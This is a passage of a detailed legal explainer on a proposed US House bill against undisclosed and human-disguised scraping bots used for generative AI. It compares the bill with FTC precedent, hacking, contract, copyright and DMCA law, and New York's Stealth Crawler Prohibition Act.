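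Publishers lose readers when people read a chatbot's answer or a search engine's AI summary and don't click through to the article. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* found that Google had been sending fewer readers to news sites since February 2025, as it expanded the AI summaries above its search results. Google, which probably matters more to publishers' traffic than any other company, gathers their pages with a crawler that identifies itself. It doesn't need a disguise, because few publishers can do without its search index.

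Publishers often quote the number of pages a company crawls for each reader it sends back. This ratio is an unreliable measure of lost readers because nobody knows how many would have come otherwise, and it fluctuates widely. Digital Applied put Anthropic's ratio at 11,122 for one week around the end of May 2026, while TechnologyChecker puts it at 988 for the third quarter. Digiday reported TollBit data showing that a similar ratio rose from 150 to 227 between the first and second quarters.

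Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce a site's human readership. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked them through robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. The drop also appeared in data on human browsing, so fewer bot visits alone don't explain it.

### Unpaid use of content

Unpaid use has little to do with traffic volume. A scraper can copy an investigation once and sell it to ten customers, and that visit adds nothing noticeable to the hosting bill.

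Disguise does publishers the most harm when the scraper is a reseller. Publishers know that Google and Meta crawl their sites and can negotiate with them, block them or sue them, but they may not know whom to approach about a disguised reseller. Brent Maynard of Akamai, which delivers web traffic and sells security tools, says in Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity* that the company taking the content is often not the one using it, and that this separation lets the resale market grow.

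The loss to a publisher is the licence fee it would otherwise have earned. That depends on whether the buyer would have paid or used another source, and on whether copyright law requires payment. Traffic data can't show either, and none of the campaign's figures include a price for the copied articles.

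## What exactly would the bill prohibit?

The House bill contains two prohibitions. The burden rule, section 2(a)(1), applies when an undeclared bot's visits are likely to harm a website or other internet service. The disguise rule, section 2(a)(2), applies when someone passes a bot off as a human user in connection with generative AI. Neither rule would make it illegal simply to run an undeclared bot.

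The text on Laurel Lee's website is a draft from six days before the bill was introduced, so the official version could differ. Brown, a technology lawyer, quotes both prohibitions from the introduced version on govinfo, the government's publications site, and they match the draft word for word. *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) quotes parts of the definitions of "bot" and "stealth bot" from Congress's website, which also match. The other definitions below come from the draft.

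### The two prohibitions

A person would violate the burden rule if all of the following were true:

- The person deployed a bot, directed it or caused its deployment.
- It was a stealth bot, meaning that it had not disclosed both its identity and its purpose.
- It accessed a website, digital platform or online service.
- The manner of access was "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" a website's or internet service's technical or commercial operation.

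The disguise rule has different elements:

- The person misrepresented, concealed or obscured the nature of a bot.
- The person did this intentionally.
- The disguise was meant to make the bot appear as a human user.
- It was for use in connection with a generative AI model or service.

The burden rule doesn't mention intent, so under its wording, forgetting to give a bot a proper user-agent string would be no defence if the bot overloaded a small site. Likely harm is enough to violate the rule. The disguise rule requires intent but not harm, so a single disguised request could violate it.

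The burden rule also doesn't require the harmed website to be the one the bot visited. If a stealth bot copied a newspaper's articles from a search engine, the newspaper's server would never receive a request, but the newspaper could still argue that the copying burdened its own commercial operation. Whether that argument would succeed depends on what "commercial operation" means, which the bill leaves open.

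### When a bot counts as a stealth bot

The U.S. Congress draft defines a bot as any software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" websites or other sources on the internet. Its examples are crawlers, spiders, fetchers, clients, user agents, AI agents and "equivalent" tools. The software doesn't have to use AI, collect anything for an AI company, or be automated.

Under the bill, a stealth bot is one that interacts with a site without first identifying itself, "including through a valid and accurate user-agent string", or without first disclosing its specific nature and purpose, including any proposed use of the page's content. The bill's examples of uses include search indexing, text and data mining, training a model, and retrieval-augmented generation.

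Either failure is enough to make a scraper a stealth bot. The definition covers a scraper that truthfully announces "AI training" but gives no name, and one that gives its real name but doesn't disclose the training. TollBit's *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content back* (2026), which supports the bill, describes the definition the same way. The bill introduces the two failures with "in particular by", so other failures could also count.

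The bill's definition of a stealth bot mentions neither intent nor permission, although Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* describes stealth bots as crawlers that intentionally hide their identity, or pose as people, to take data without permission. Many simple scripts send only the default name of the programming library they use, and such a script could be a stealth bot even if its author never thought about hiding. A bot that has the site owner's permission could also count as one.

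The bill doesn't make clear whose identity a bot has to disclose. It refers to "its identity", meaning the bot's, and doesn't mention the operator, whereas New York's bill would require the name of the company behind the software. A string such as "NewsFetcher/1.0" might be valid and accurate without telling a publisher whom to contact. A court might decide, though, that a made-up product name doesn't identify anything.

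The bot must disclose its purpose "at the time access is requested" and in a format that the site's operator can access. A line in the request's headers would satisfy this, since the server receives the headers before it sends the page. But the user-agent string may be too short for all the details. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, raise this problem with New York's bill, which they think may require more than the string can technically hold. The House bill mentions the string only in connection with identity, so the bot's operator could state the purpose in another header, or perhaps on a web page that the string links to.

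On each visit, OpenAI's search crawler and Perplexity's fetcher send a name and a link to a page about the bot. If the link counts as disclosure at the time of access, and the page lists every intended use, they probably comply. If the link doesn't count, they are stealth bots despite giving their names. TollBit cites Google's crawler as a well-behaved bot that already identifies itself, but publishers can't tell from the name "Googlebot" whether Google will use a page for search results, for the AI summaries above them, or for both.

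The duty covers only "proposed" uses. If a company collected pages for a search index and decided a year later to train a model on them, its original disclosure would still have been accurate, and the bill wouldn't require it to tell the publishers about the new use. Resellers may not know what their customers will do with the content. They could truthfully disclose the use as "for resale," but a court might not find that specific enough.

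### Passing a bot off as a person

The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It defines generative AI as AI "capable of generating content" such as code, images, music, text, simulations, 3D renderings or videos, so a language model qualifies even if its owner only uses it to sort documents. The phrase "in connection with" is also loose. It clearly covers collecting text for training and fetching a page to answer a chatbot user's question, and it might also cover a scraper that uses a language model only to tidy up its results.

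The rule covers only bots disguised as humans. An operator who sends Chrome's user-agent string from a script, or makes a bot imitate human mouse movements, could violate it if the aim was to look like a person. An operator whose bot falsely calls itself GPTBot would not, because GPTBot is another bot. Such impostors, including the fake AI assistants that Forrester found, would still be stealth bots because their user-agent strings are inaccurate, but their operators would be liable only if the visits were likely to harm a site.

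It is unclear whether the disguise rule covers all bots or only stealth bots. The rule refers to "the bot", and the only bot mentioned before it is the stealth bot in the burden rule. But the bill defines "bot" separately and uses "stealth bot" elsewhere when it means one, so "the bot" could mean any bot. Rep. Laurel Lee's office summarises the rule as a ban on deceptive "stealth bots", which suggests the narrower meaning.

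Whether "the bot" means any bot or only a stealth bot would rarely matter, because a bot that poses as a person has seldom disclosed its identity. An exception would be a bot that puts its true name and purpose in its headers but also imitates human typing and connects through a residential proxy to get past a site's defences. That bot isn't a stealth bot, because it has made the required disclosures, but its operator may still have obscured its nature if "the bot" means any bot.

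A defendant might go further and argue that "the bot" means a stealth bot that is likely to burden a site, as in the burden rule. This argument is weak because, on that reading, almost anyone who violated the disguise rule would already have violated the burden rule, and courts try not to read a clause in a way that makes it redundant.

The disguise rule doesn't mention collecting data either, although Rep. Gus Bilirakis describes bots that impersonate people "while collecting data" for generative AI. The rule could therefore apply to a fake social media account if software accesses the platform, a language model writes the posts, and the owner pretends that a person wrote them. The sponsors don't mention fake accounts and may not have intended to cover them.

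### How the summaries differ from the text

The bill prohibits deploying a stealth bot only if the access is likely to harm a site, and it mentions disclosure only in its definition of a stealth bot. Lee's office says that the bill "requires automated web crawlers to accurately identify themselves" and to disclose their purpose, but the text contains no such requirement. The News/Media Alliance overstates the bill further by describing it as "mandating transparency for all bots".

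Opponents describe the bill in much the same way, as Daly and Noble do with the Senate version. Bailey and Vartanian write that the House bill would force anyone who accesses a website automatically to disclose their identity and purpose, though they also quote the clause about likely harm. Brown more accurately points out that the bill "does not simply ban every unidentified bot".

In practice, the bill might still push most operators to disclose. An operator can't see a site's server capacity or hosting bills, so it often can't tell in advance whether its visits will be a burden. Adding a name and a purpose to each request takes little work and removes the risk of violating the burden rule. A lower threshold for what counts as a burden would bring the bill closer to the general duty to disclose described in the summaries.

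Other summaries differ from the bill's wording. The News/Media Alliance's resource page describes a ban on using stealth bots in a way that "damages, impairs, or burdens" a site. It omits "reasonably likely", which makes the burden rule sound narrower than it is. The page also limits the disguise rule to "AI bots", although the rule would also cover an ordinary script that copies articles for a language model. TollBit's summary omits "stealth" from the burden rule, saying that a person can't deploy "a bot" in a way likely to burden a site. This makes the rule sound much broader, as if it banned all excessive crawling, including by declared bots.

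The bill also would not require AI companies to obtain consent, pay publishers or follow the requests in a site's robots.txt file. It would give publishers more limited tools to control their content than the News/Media Alliance promises. A publisher that knows a bot's name can block it. If an AI company's bot then returned under a browser's name to get around the block, the company would probably violate the disguise rule.

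### What is a burden on "commercial operation"?

"Damage" and "impair" suggest harm that a site owner would notice. "Burden" is weaker, and the bill doesn't add a threshold such as "substantially". Every request uses a little of a server's capacity. If that were enough, the requirement of likely harm would exclude nothing, so a court would probably look for more. Bailey and Vartanian, one of whom works at the Internet Archive, complain that the bill sets no standard. The bill doesn't authorise the FTC to issue regulations, so judges would have to decide how much of a burden is enough.

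A bot could burden a site's "technical operation" by slowing it down or forcing the owner to rent more servers. It is less clear what counts as a "commercial" burden. TollBit understands it as the business harm of having content "taken and resold out from under you". On this reading, copying one valuable investigation could be enough if it cost the publisher a sale. The bill's text gives this reading some support, because "commercial" must cover something that "technical" doesn't, and because operators have to disclose what they will do with the content, which would matter little if the bill were only about server load.

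But the burden has to come from how the bot gains access. Resale happens later, and it costs the publisher the same whether or not the bot identified itself when it copied the article. "Operation" also suggests running a business more than the income from it. "Commercial" would still have a use on this narrower reading, because bots that pass for readers distort the audience figures that advertisers rely on and can trigger charges for advertisements that nobody saw. Paying for bot management might also count as a commercial burden.

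Under New York's bill, stealth crawlers may not burden a news site's operation "or otherwise cause a news site economic harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*. TollBit reports that the News/Media Alliance, which wrote the House bill, also helped draft New York's. The Alliance therefore had wording available that clearly covers lost income, but the House bill doesn't use it. A publisher could reply that the word "otherwise" implies that a burden on operation is one kind of economic harm.

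The narrower reading fits the House text better, mainly because of the words "in a manner". The broader reading is plausible enough that a cautious company couldn't ignore it before a court ruled.

The bill also doesn't explain how to treat the combined effect of many bots. A hundred scrapers might each make too few requests to matter but together force a publisher to buy more capacity. The burden rule depends on how one person's bot accessed a site, so each operator could argue that its own share was harmless.

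### Four cases

The elements lead to quite different results for four common kinds of software:

| Case | Is it a stealth bot? | Burden rule | Disguise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training crawler that ignores robots.txt at high volume | No, if it also discloses its purpose | No violation | No violation |
| Disguised scraper working for an AI company | Yes | Violation if a burden is likely | Violation by the scraping firm, perhaps not by its customer |
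| Undeclared price monitor making few requests | Yes | Probably no violation | No violation unless it involves generative AI |
| Person using an ordinary browser | Yes, on a literal reading | Very rarely a violation | No violation |

The bill wouldn't prohibit a declared crawler from burdening a site, because its burden rule applies only to stealth bots. ByteDance's Bytespider, for example, identified itself but largely ignored robots.txt in the Duke University test. If it also disclosed what ByteDance does with the pages, the bill wouldn't affect it, however many pages it took. Bailey and Vartanian raise the same problem with New York's bill, giving the example of a company that identifies itself and then accesses a site 10,000 times a minute. That company would also comply with the House bill.

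Before Lee introduced the bill, EFF had argued that the real problem is overaggressive crawling and that unmasking crawlers won't solve it. That criticism is right in this case. Supporters can answer that a site can block a declared crawler by name, and that refusing a request usually uses fewer server resources than delivering the page. But blocking only helps sites that have the tools and staff to do it, and it doesn't help a publisher that wants to stay in a company's search results and only wants the crawler to slow down.

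If the crawler instead gives its name but not its purpose, it is a stealth bot, and 10,000 requests a minute would very probably be a burden. The operator could then be liable for omitting one line about AI training, even though including it would not have reduced the load on the server.

### Hired scrapers

Suppose an AI company pays a scraping firm to collect 10,000 news articles for training, and the firm labels its requests as coming from Chrome and routes them through residential proxies. TollBit, which has catalogued nearly 40 scraping vendors, says they charge up to $22.50 per thousand pages, so the job would cost no more than $225. Spread over a week, the requests would average about one a minute.

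The scraping firm would violate the disguise rule because it intentionally made its bot look human and the articles were for a generative model. The firm might say that it sells to many kinds of customers and didn't know what this one wanted the articles for. The bill doesn't specify whether a violation requires the firm to know about the AI use or only to intend the disguise.

The AI company would be harder to hold liable. The disguise rule covers a person who misrepresents a bot, but does not mention directing or causing someone else to do so. If the company only ordered articles from the firm, it may not have misrepresented anything. It could be liable if it had asked for the disguise, or if a court treated the firm's conduct as the company's own.

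The burden rule covers customers, because it applies to anyone who "direct[s]" a stealth bot or causes its deployment. Brown considers this an important question for any business that outsources data collection. The business may need to know how a vendor got its data, not only that the sources were public. At least as written, the rule can apply even if the customer didn't know the bot was undeclared.

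However, the burden rule also requires likely harm, and one request a minute wouldn't strain a newspaper's server. The AI company's liability could therefore depend on whether taking the articles burdens the newspaper's commercial operation. On TollBit's reading, it probably does. On the narrower reading, the bill could punish the scraping firm but not its customer, even though publishers complain that companies using their content hide behind such intermediaries.

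The bill is even harder to apply to customers further removed from the scraping. A company that buys an existing dataset didn't cause the visits that produced it. A subscriber that pays for daily updates comes closer to causing visits, since its payments keep the bots running. TollBit mentions the fitness app Strava, whose chief executive said that an AI company had used an aggregator to hide its scraping of the site. The AI company may well have directed the bots if it chose the pages for the aggregator to fetch, but it probably didn't if it bought copies that the aggregator already had.

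The bill may also cover the scraper's suppliers. BrowserBase rents out cloud browsers, so it arguably deploys the bots that its customers direct. A residential proxy company only carries the traffic, and the bill has no clause about helping others violate it. Bailey and Vartanian complain that researchers may not be able to tell what it means to "deploy" a crawler in a prohibited way.

### Price monitors and browsers

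Brown lists price monitoring among the activities that the bill's definitions could affect, though it has nothing to do with training AI. If a retailer's script looks up 200 of a competitor's prices once a day and identifies itself as Chrome, it is a stealth bot because it doesn't disclose who runs it or why. But 200 requests a day are no technical burden. If the retailer then undercuts the competitor, the competitor's lost sales result from prices that any shopper could have read, not from how the script read them. This would be illegal only under a very broad reading of "commercial".

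The disguise rule wouldn't apply to an ordinary script that looks for a number next to a dollar sign. It might apply if the retailer used a language model to find the price on each page, because the disguised bot would then arguably be "for use in connection with" generative AI. The rule wouldn't require any harm. If two retailers made the same 200 requests to the same site, only the one using a language model could be liable. A reporter who used a language model to check prices for discrimination would face the same risk.

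An ordinary browser also fits the bill's definition of a bot. Chrome is software that accesses websites, and the bill's list of examples includes "client" and "user agent", which engineers use as general terms that cover browsers. Chrome passes the identity test because it sends a string with its own name. But it doesn't disclose why its user wants the page, so on a literal reading it fails the purpose test and counts as a stealth bot.

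That would seldom make a reader liable. Reading an article doesn't burden a site, and a browser operated by a person isn't disguised as a human user. The hardest case is a reader with an ad blocker, which removes the advertising that pays for the page. If lost income counts as a burden on commercial operation, the wording of the burden rule covers ad blocking.

The FTC is very unlikely to sue newspaper readers, and a court would have good reasons to reject such a case. The bill's title refers to bots, and "client" and "user agent" appear in a list with crawlers and spiders, which suggests that these terms mean similar tools. But a statutory definition normally overrides a word's everyday meaning, and this one is expressly not limited to its examples. Lee's summary refers to "automated" crawlers. Adding that word to the definition would exclude a person clicking through a news site, but the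 definition would still cover a podcast app that checks for new episodes overnight.

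## Who would enforce it, and what would it add to existing law?

The FTC and state officials would decide which violations to pursue, because the House bill gives websites no right to sue. A newspaper that caught a disguised scraper could complain to the FTC or to its state's attorney general. It could still sue under existing laws, which the bill would not change.

### How a case would proceed

The FTC could sue in any federal district court for an injunction or a civil penalty of up to $53,000 per violation. That maximum would rise each January with consumer prices. A judge could order far less than the $53,000 that AdExchanger gives as the cost of each violation.

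The draft bill also gives the FTC the powers it has under the FTC Act, including the power to demand documents and testimony before suing. That would help when a site has logged only an IP address. The FTC Act's limits would probably apply too. The Act doesn't cover most non-profits, so a state would probably have to bring any case against a non-profit archive.

The bill would mainly give the FTC the power to collect penalties. The agency can already sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it generally can't collect a penalty for a first offence unless a specific rule or statute provides for one.

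A state attorney general, or another state official or agency, could sue in federal court on behalf of the state's residents. "State" includes US territories and federally recognised tribes. The court could order the defendant to stop, to comply, or to pay damages or other compensation to residents. A publisher could get money under the bill only through such a suit, and would have to count as a resident and show a loss.

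The bill does not list civil penalties among the remedies available to states, although Foushee's statement in Rep. Gus Bilirakis's press release describes states pursuing them. A state could argue that "other legal and equitable relief" includes penalties, but courts are usually reluctant to read them into general wording. Without penalties, a state would have to prove what the bot visits cost its residents, and publishers have released few such figures.

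A state must send the FTC written notice and a copy of its complaint before suing, or immediately afterwards if advance notice isn't feasible. The FTC may then join the case and appeal the result. If the FTC or the US Attorney General sues first, no state may sue the defendants named in that complaint over the same violations until the federal case ends. If the FTC sued only a scraping firm, for example, Texas could still sue the AI company that hired it.

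The FTC and the states would have six years to sue. That is longer than the usual five years for federal penalties or three years for copyright claims, but the period would start on the day of the violation, even if nobody noticed the bot until much later. The law would apply only to conduct starting 180 days after enactment, so it wouldn't cover the copying that prompted the campaign.

The draft doesn't let the FTC issue regulations, yet its provisions on state suits refer to violations of "a regulation promulgated" under the bill. That phrase is probably left over from another bill. The FTC could publish informal guidance on, say, whether a link in the user-agent string counts as disclosure, but a court wouldn't have to follow it.

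Some publishers might still be able to sue indirectly. California's unfair competition law lets a business that has lost money challenge a practice that another law forbids, even if the other law gives the business no right to sue. The House bill preserves state remedies, so a publisher could try to get an injunction this way, but the California law doesn't provide damages.

### What counts as one violation?

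The bill doesn't define a "violation", and the maximum penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts them. Suppose an operator illegally sends 10,000 requests to one site over 30 days, with some on each day:

| One violation is | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each request | 10,000 | $530 million |
| Each day | 30 | $1.59 million |
| The whole campaign | 1 | $53,000 |

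Even the lowest figure is more than 200 times the $225 that a scraping vendor might charge for 10,000 pages.

The wording of the burden rule favours counting each campaign as one violation. The rule prohibits deploying a stealth bot, and an operator who runs one bot on one site for a month has arguably deployed it once. Counting each request is more plausible under the disguise rule, which prohibits misrepresenting a bot, because every request sent under Chrome's name repeats the misrepresentation. Counting each day has some support in the FTC Act, which treats each day of a continuing failure to comply with an FTC rule as a separate violation. A court might take that approach because the House bill incorporates the Act's "applicable terms and conditions".

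If violations are counted by campaign, a campaign across many sites could still count as one violation or as one per site. The maximum penalty for a month of scraping 500 newspapers could therefore be $53,000 or $26.5 million. Martinez and colleagues find a similar uncertainty in New York's bill.

A $530 million penalty for 10,000 page requests is very unlikely. The FTC Act requires judges to consider the defendant's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But the threat of a huge penalty could push a company to settle, and a cautious operator would have little idea how much it was risking.

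### The FTC's record on ticket bots

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 offers the best evidence of how the FTC might enforce the bill. It prohibits bypassing the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. Its maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Meadowlands Media, almost the same as the House bill's.

The FTC brought no cases under the BOTS Act in the law's first four years. In January 2021, it took action against three New York brokers that it alleged had bought more than 150,000 tickets. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026) describes this as the only enforcement before President Trump issued an executive order on ticket sales in 2025. Later that year, the FTC sued the broker Key Investment Group, and also Live Nation and Ticketmaster. In July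 2026, it sued and settled with Elite Events, a Georgia broker.

If the 2021 settlements count separately, that makes six cases in nearly ten years, half of them after the president had made ticket resale a priority. Four ended in settlements:

| Defendant | Year | Penalty | Amount payable |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Concert Specials | 2021 | $16 million | $1.57 million |
| Just In Time Tickets | 2021 | $11.2 million | $1.64 million |
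| Cartisim | 2021 | $4.4 million | $0.50 million |
| Elite Events | 2026 | $10.7 million | $0.30 million |

In each case the FTC suspended most of the penalty because the defendants couldn't afford it. They will owe the full amount if they lied about their finances. The money goes to the US Treasury, so fans who paid inflated prices get none of it.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) accuses Elite of exceeding the ticket limit at 2,431 events and collecting 86,869 tickets for them. At $53,088 per violation, the maximum penalty would have been about $129 million if each event counted as a violation, or $4.6 billion if each ticket did. Elite agreed to a $10.7 million penalty but has to pay only $300,000. That is less than a tenth of the $3.5 million in profit that the FTC says Elite made from reselling those tickets, so a broker could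 reasonably conclude that breaking the law was profitable.

A large AI company couldn't claim that it was unable to pay, so a case against one might bring in much more. It could also afford to fight the case. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Key Investment Group sued the FTC in July 2025 to block the investigation, saying that it hadn't used bots. In August, the FTC accused it of using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al* reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case, because the BOTS Act doesn't apply only to bots. In May, the FTC was still trying to end a constitutional challenge.

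The record suggests the FTC would bring a few prominent cases and leave routine scraping alone. Luján's separate bill to strengthen enforcement of the BOTS Act suggests he thinks current enforcement is too weak.

### Finding the operator and reaching it abroad

Ticket brokers are easier to identify than scrapers because they need accounts, payment cards and somewhere to resell the tickets. The FTC says Elite's owners appeared in a CBS documentary in April 2025 and boasted about their circumvention software. A bot that reads free articles may leave only the IP address of a residential proxy.

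The FTC could demand customer records from the proxy company, if that company is within reach and keeps records. The agency could also start from the AI product. Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) describes Reddit's claim that it planted a test post that only Google's crawler could see and found its contents in Perplexity's answers within hours. Like Seiden and colleagues' test pages, this shows which service has the text but not who collected it. Once a lawsuit is under way, the court can make the AI company disclose its suppliers.

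In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies it accused of supplying or enabling the scraping. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) describes the three, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, as "masking their identities, hiding their locations" and disguising their scrapers as ordinary people. An operator that works for one private customer would be much harder to find than these companies, which have names and products to sell.

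The FTC has some legal reach over operators abroad. The FTC Act covers foreign conduct that causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the US, and the House bill would give the agency the same jurisdiction. A US court would also need authority over the company, which is easier to establish if the company has American customers.

Collecting penalties from operators abroad is harder because foreign courts generally won't enforce another country's penalties. An operator with no staff or assets in the US could ignore the judgment. Elite employed hundreds of ticket buyers, many of them abroad, but the FTC could reach the firm through its owners in Georgia. The FTC could also sue an American company that directed a foreign scraper, at least under the burden rule. If both the scraper and its customer are abroad, the bill would do little, even though the News/Media Alliance promotes it partly as protection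 against foreign operators.

### Computer crime law and contract

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". Victims can sue if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Publishers have difficulty using the act because a page open to everyone doesn't obviously require authorisation.

The leading case is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which workers might soon leave. In 2017, LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and tried to block its bots, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2019 that the hacking law probably didn't apply to public profiles. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and it reached the same result in 2022. That ruling was preliminary and binds only federal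 courts in that region. It doesn't cover pages behind a login, which are at issue in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over an AI shopping agent.

The House bill applies whether or not the bot's access was authorised, so a disguised bot could violate it on a page that anyone may read. The hacking law is weakest on such pages.

LinkedIn eventually won under contract law. The trial judge found in November 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a ban on further scraping. But hiQ had agreed to LinkedIn's terms. The operator of a bot that never logs in may not have agreed to any, and courts often refuse to enforce terms that a site merely links to at the bottom of a page.

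A publisher's contract claim may fail even if the agreement is valid. In 2024, a federal court in California dismissed X Corp.'s claims that Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and proxies, had breached X's terms by scraping. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) explains that the court found these claims conflicted with the Copyright Act. Under a doctrine called pre-emption, federal law overrides conflicting state contract law. Appeals courts disagree about how far copyright law overrides contracts that restrict copying, so the outcome may depend on where the publisher sues.

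A federal disclosure law would avoid both problems. It would bind operators who had never accepted a site's terms, and the Copyright Act would not pre-empt it, because that Act pre-empts only state law.

### Trespass

Website owners can also claim trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, such as a server. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered an auction comparison site to stop crawling eBay without permission. Bidder's Edge had been making about 100,000 requests a day, a small share of eBay's traffic. The judge considered the risk that other companies would do the same and together overload the servers.

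California's highest court took a stricter view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel workers, and Intel argued that this was a trespass on its computers. The court rejected the claim because the emails hadn't damaged the computers or impaired how they worked. A publisher bringing a trespass claim in California must therefore show more than unwanted visits by bots.

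The House bill's burden rule resembles a federal version of trespass with an easier test, because likely harm is enough and the harm can be to the site's commercial operation. The eBay judge's reasoning might also help the FTC argue that many small scrapers can each contribute to a burden. The bill adds nothing against a crawler that identifies itself but floods a site, though the site owner may still have a trespass claim.

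### Copyright

Publishers can sue scrapers and AI companies for copying articles whose copyright they own. For wilful infringement, a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the publisher registered it in time. The main limits are that copyright doesn't protect facts and that fair use permits some copying without consent. Courts haven't settled how far fair use covers generative AI.

In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher of sites such as PCMag and IGN sued over both the collection of its articles and ChatGPT's output. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein accepted that AI output could support an infringement claim, and that deliberately removing copyright information could support a separate claim. Stein also followed earlier decisions that copyright law pre-empts unjust enrichment claims over AI training,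 so a publisher can't easily avoid a fair use defence by suing for unjust enrichment over the same copying.

The House bill would prohibit disguising a bot even if the AI company's use of the articles was fair use. Complying with the bill would not protect an operator from a copyright claim. Disclosure would help a publisher bring such a claim, because the publisher could see from its logs who took an article and for what purpose, but operators that expect to be sued have the most reason to withhold that information.

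### Getting round access controls

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 overlaps most with the stealth bot bill. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and it lets anyone injured by a violation sue for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. If each of the 10,000 requests in the earlier example counted as an act, the plaintiff could receive between $2 million and $25 million. Penalties under the House bill would go to the government instead.

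A robots.txt file isn't an access control in this sense. Stein ruled in the Ziff Davis case that ignoring one does not violate section 1201. According to Sookman, this was the first such ruling in an AI copyright case.

A system that actively blocks bots may qualify. Two judges considered this in July 2026 in separate suits over SerpApi, a Texas company that sells data from Google's search results. Both suits concern SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025. When a request comes from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends a challenge, a small script that an ordinary browser runs without its user noticing. Bots that can't respond correctly don't get the results. Google says SerpApi evades SearchGuard by making its requests look like they come from people and by sharing one browser's solved challenge with other browsers.

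Google lost the first round of its own suit on 20 July. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* gives two reasons. First, section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the claims over search results that contain no copyrighted material. Second, where results did contain copyrighted material, such as a licensed picture, Google hadn't shown that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect it. The judge accepted, however, that disguising automated requests as human could be circumvention.

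On 31 July, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity continue. Reddit licenses its content to Google, and it alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to take that content from Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises how Engelmayer dealt with the main objections:

- SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any person can read. Engelmayer compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors.
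- SerpApi argued that the snippets in search results are too short for copyright. Engelmayer found that at least some were probably creative enough.
- Reddit described licence terms that required Google to protect its content, so it had plausibly authorised SearchGuard.
- Perplexity could be liable as well as SerpApi, because Reddit alleged that it had set up and run the searches itself.

The rulings differ partly because the plaintiffs told the court different things about their licences. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests that companies with well-documented licences and security duties will be better placed to sue. Google's amended complaint added licensing terms, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*. On 24 August, SerpApi asked the court to dismiss that complaint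 too, again disputing Google's authority to act for copyright owners (SerpApi, 2026).

Both July rulings came early in the cases, when the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. Whitford (2026), in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, calls Engelmayer's interpretation of the law broad, and an appeals court could narrow it. Reddit's suit was still active in November, when Perplexity gave up trying to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

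If Engelmayer's reading stands, a publisher with a working bot-blocking system and copyrighted articles may need the House bill less than its supporters suggest. Reddit's claims are based on the use of proxies and fake user-agent strings, which the disguise rule also targets. The claims also cover Perplexity as the customer, which the disguise rule might not. Engelmayer accepted that Reddit had plausibly lost licence fees, since Perplexity had less reason to pay Reddit if it could get the content through SerpApi.

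The bill would add more for sites that have no technical barrier or whose content isn't protected by copyright, such as a small local paper that relies on robots.txt or a site that lists prices. Those sites couldn't use section 1201 against a disguised bot because they would have to show circumvention and a copyrighted work. The House bill wouldn't require them to show either, but they would need to persuade the FTC or a state attorney general to take the case.

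## How does it compare with New York's bill and other proposals?

New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act would also leave lawsuits to public officials, but publishers could first find out who runs a bot. Democrats Senator Michael Gianaris and Assembly member Steven Otis sponsored it. The Senate passed the bill 60 to 1 on 2 June 2026, and the Assembly passed it three days later, according to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026). As of 5 December, Governor Kathy Hochul doesn't appear to have signed or vetoed it.

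### Which news sources it covers

The House bill covers websites of every kind, but New York's protects only news. New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), the final text (S9934A), sets four tests for a "covered news source":

- It informs the public in a way comparable to traditional journalism.
- It spends substantial labour, skill and money on producing content.
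- It publishes or updates content at least monthly and has a process for correcting errors.
- It has at least 1,000 monthly active viewers, listeners, users or subscribers in New York.

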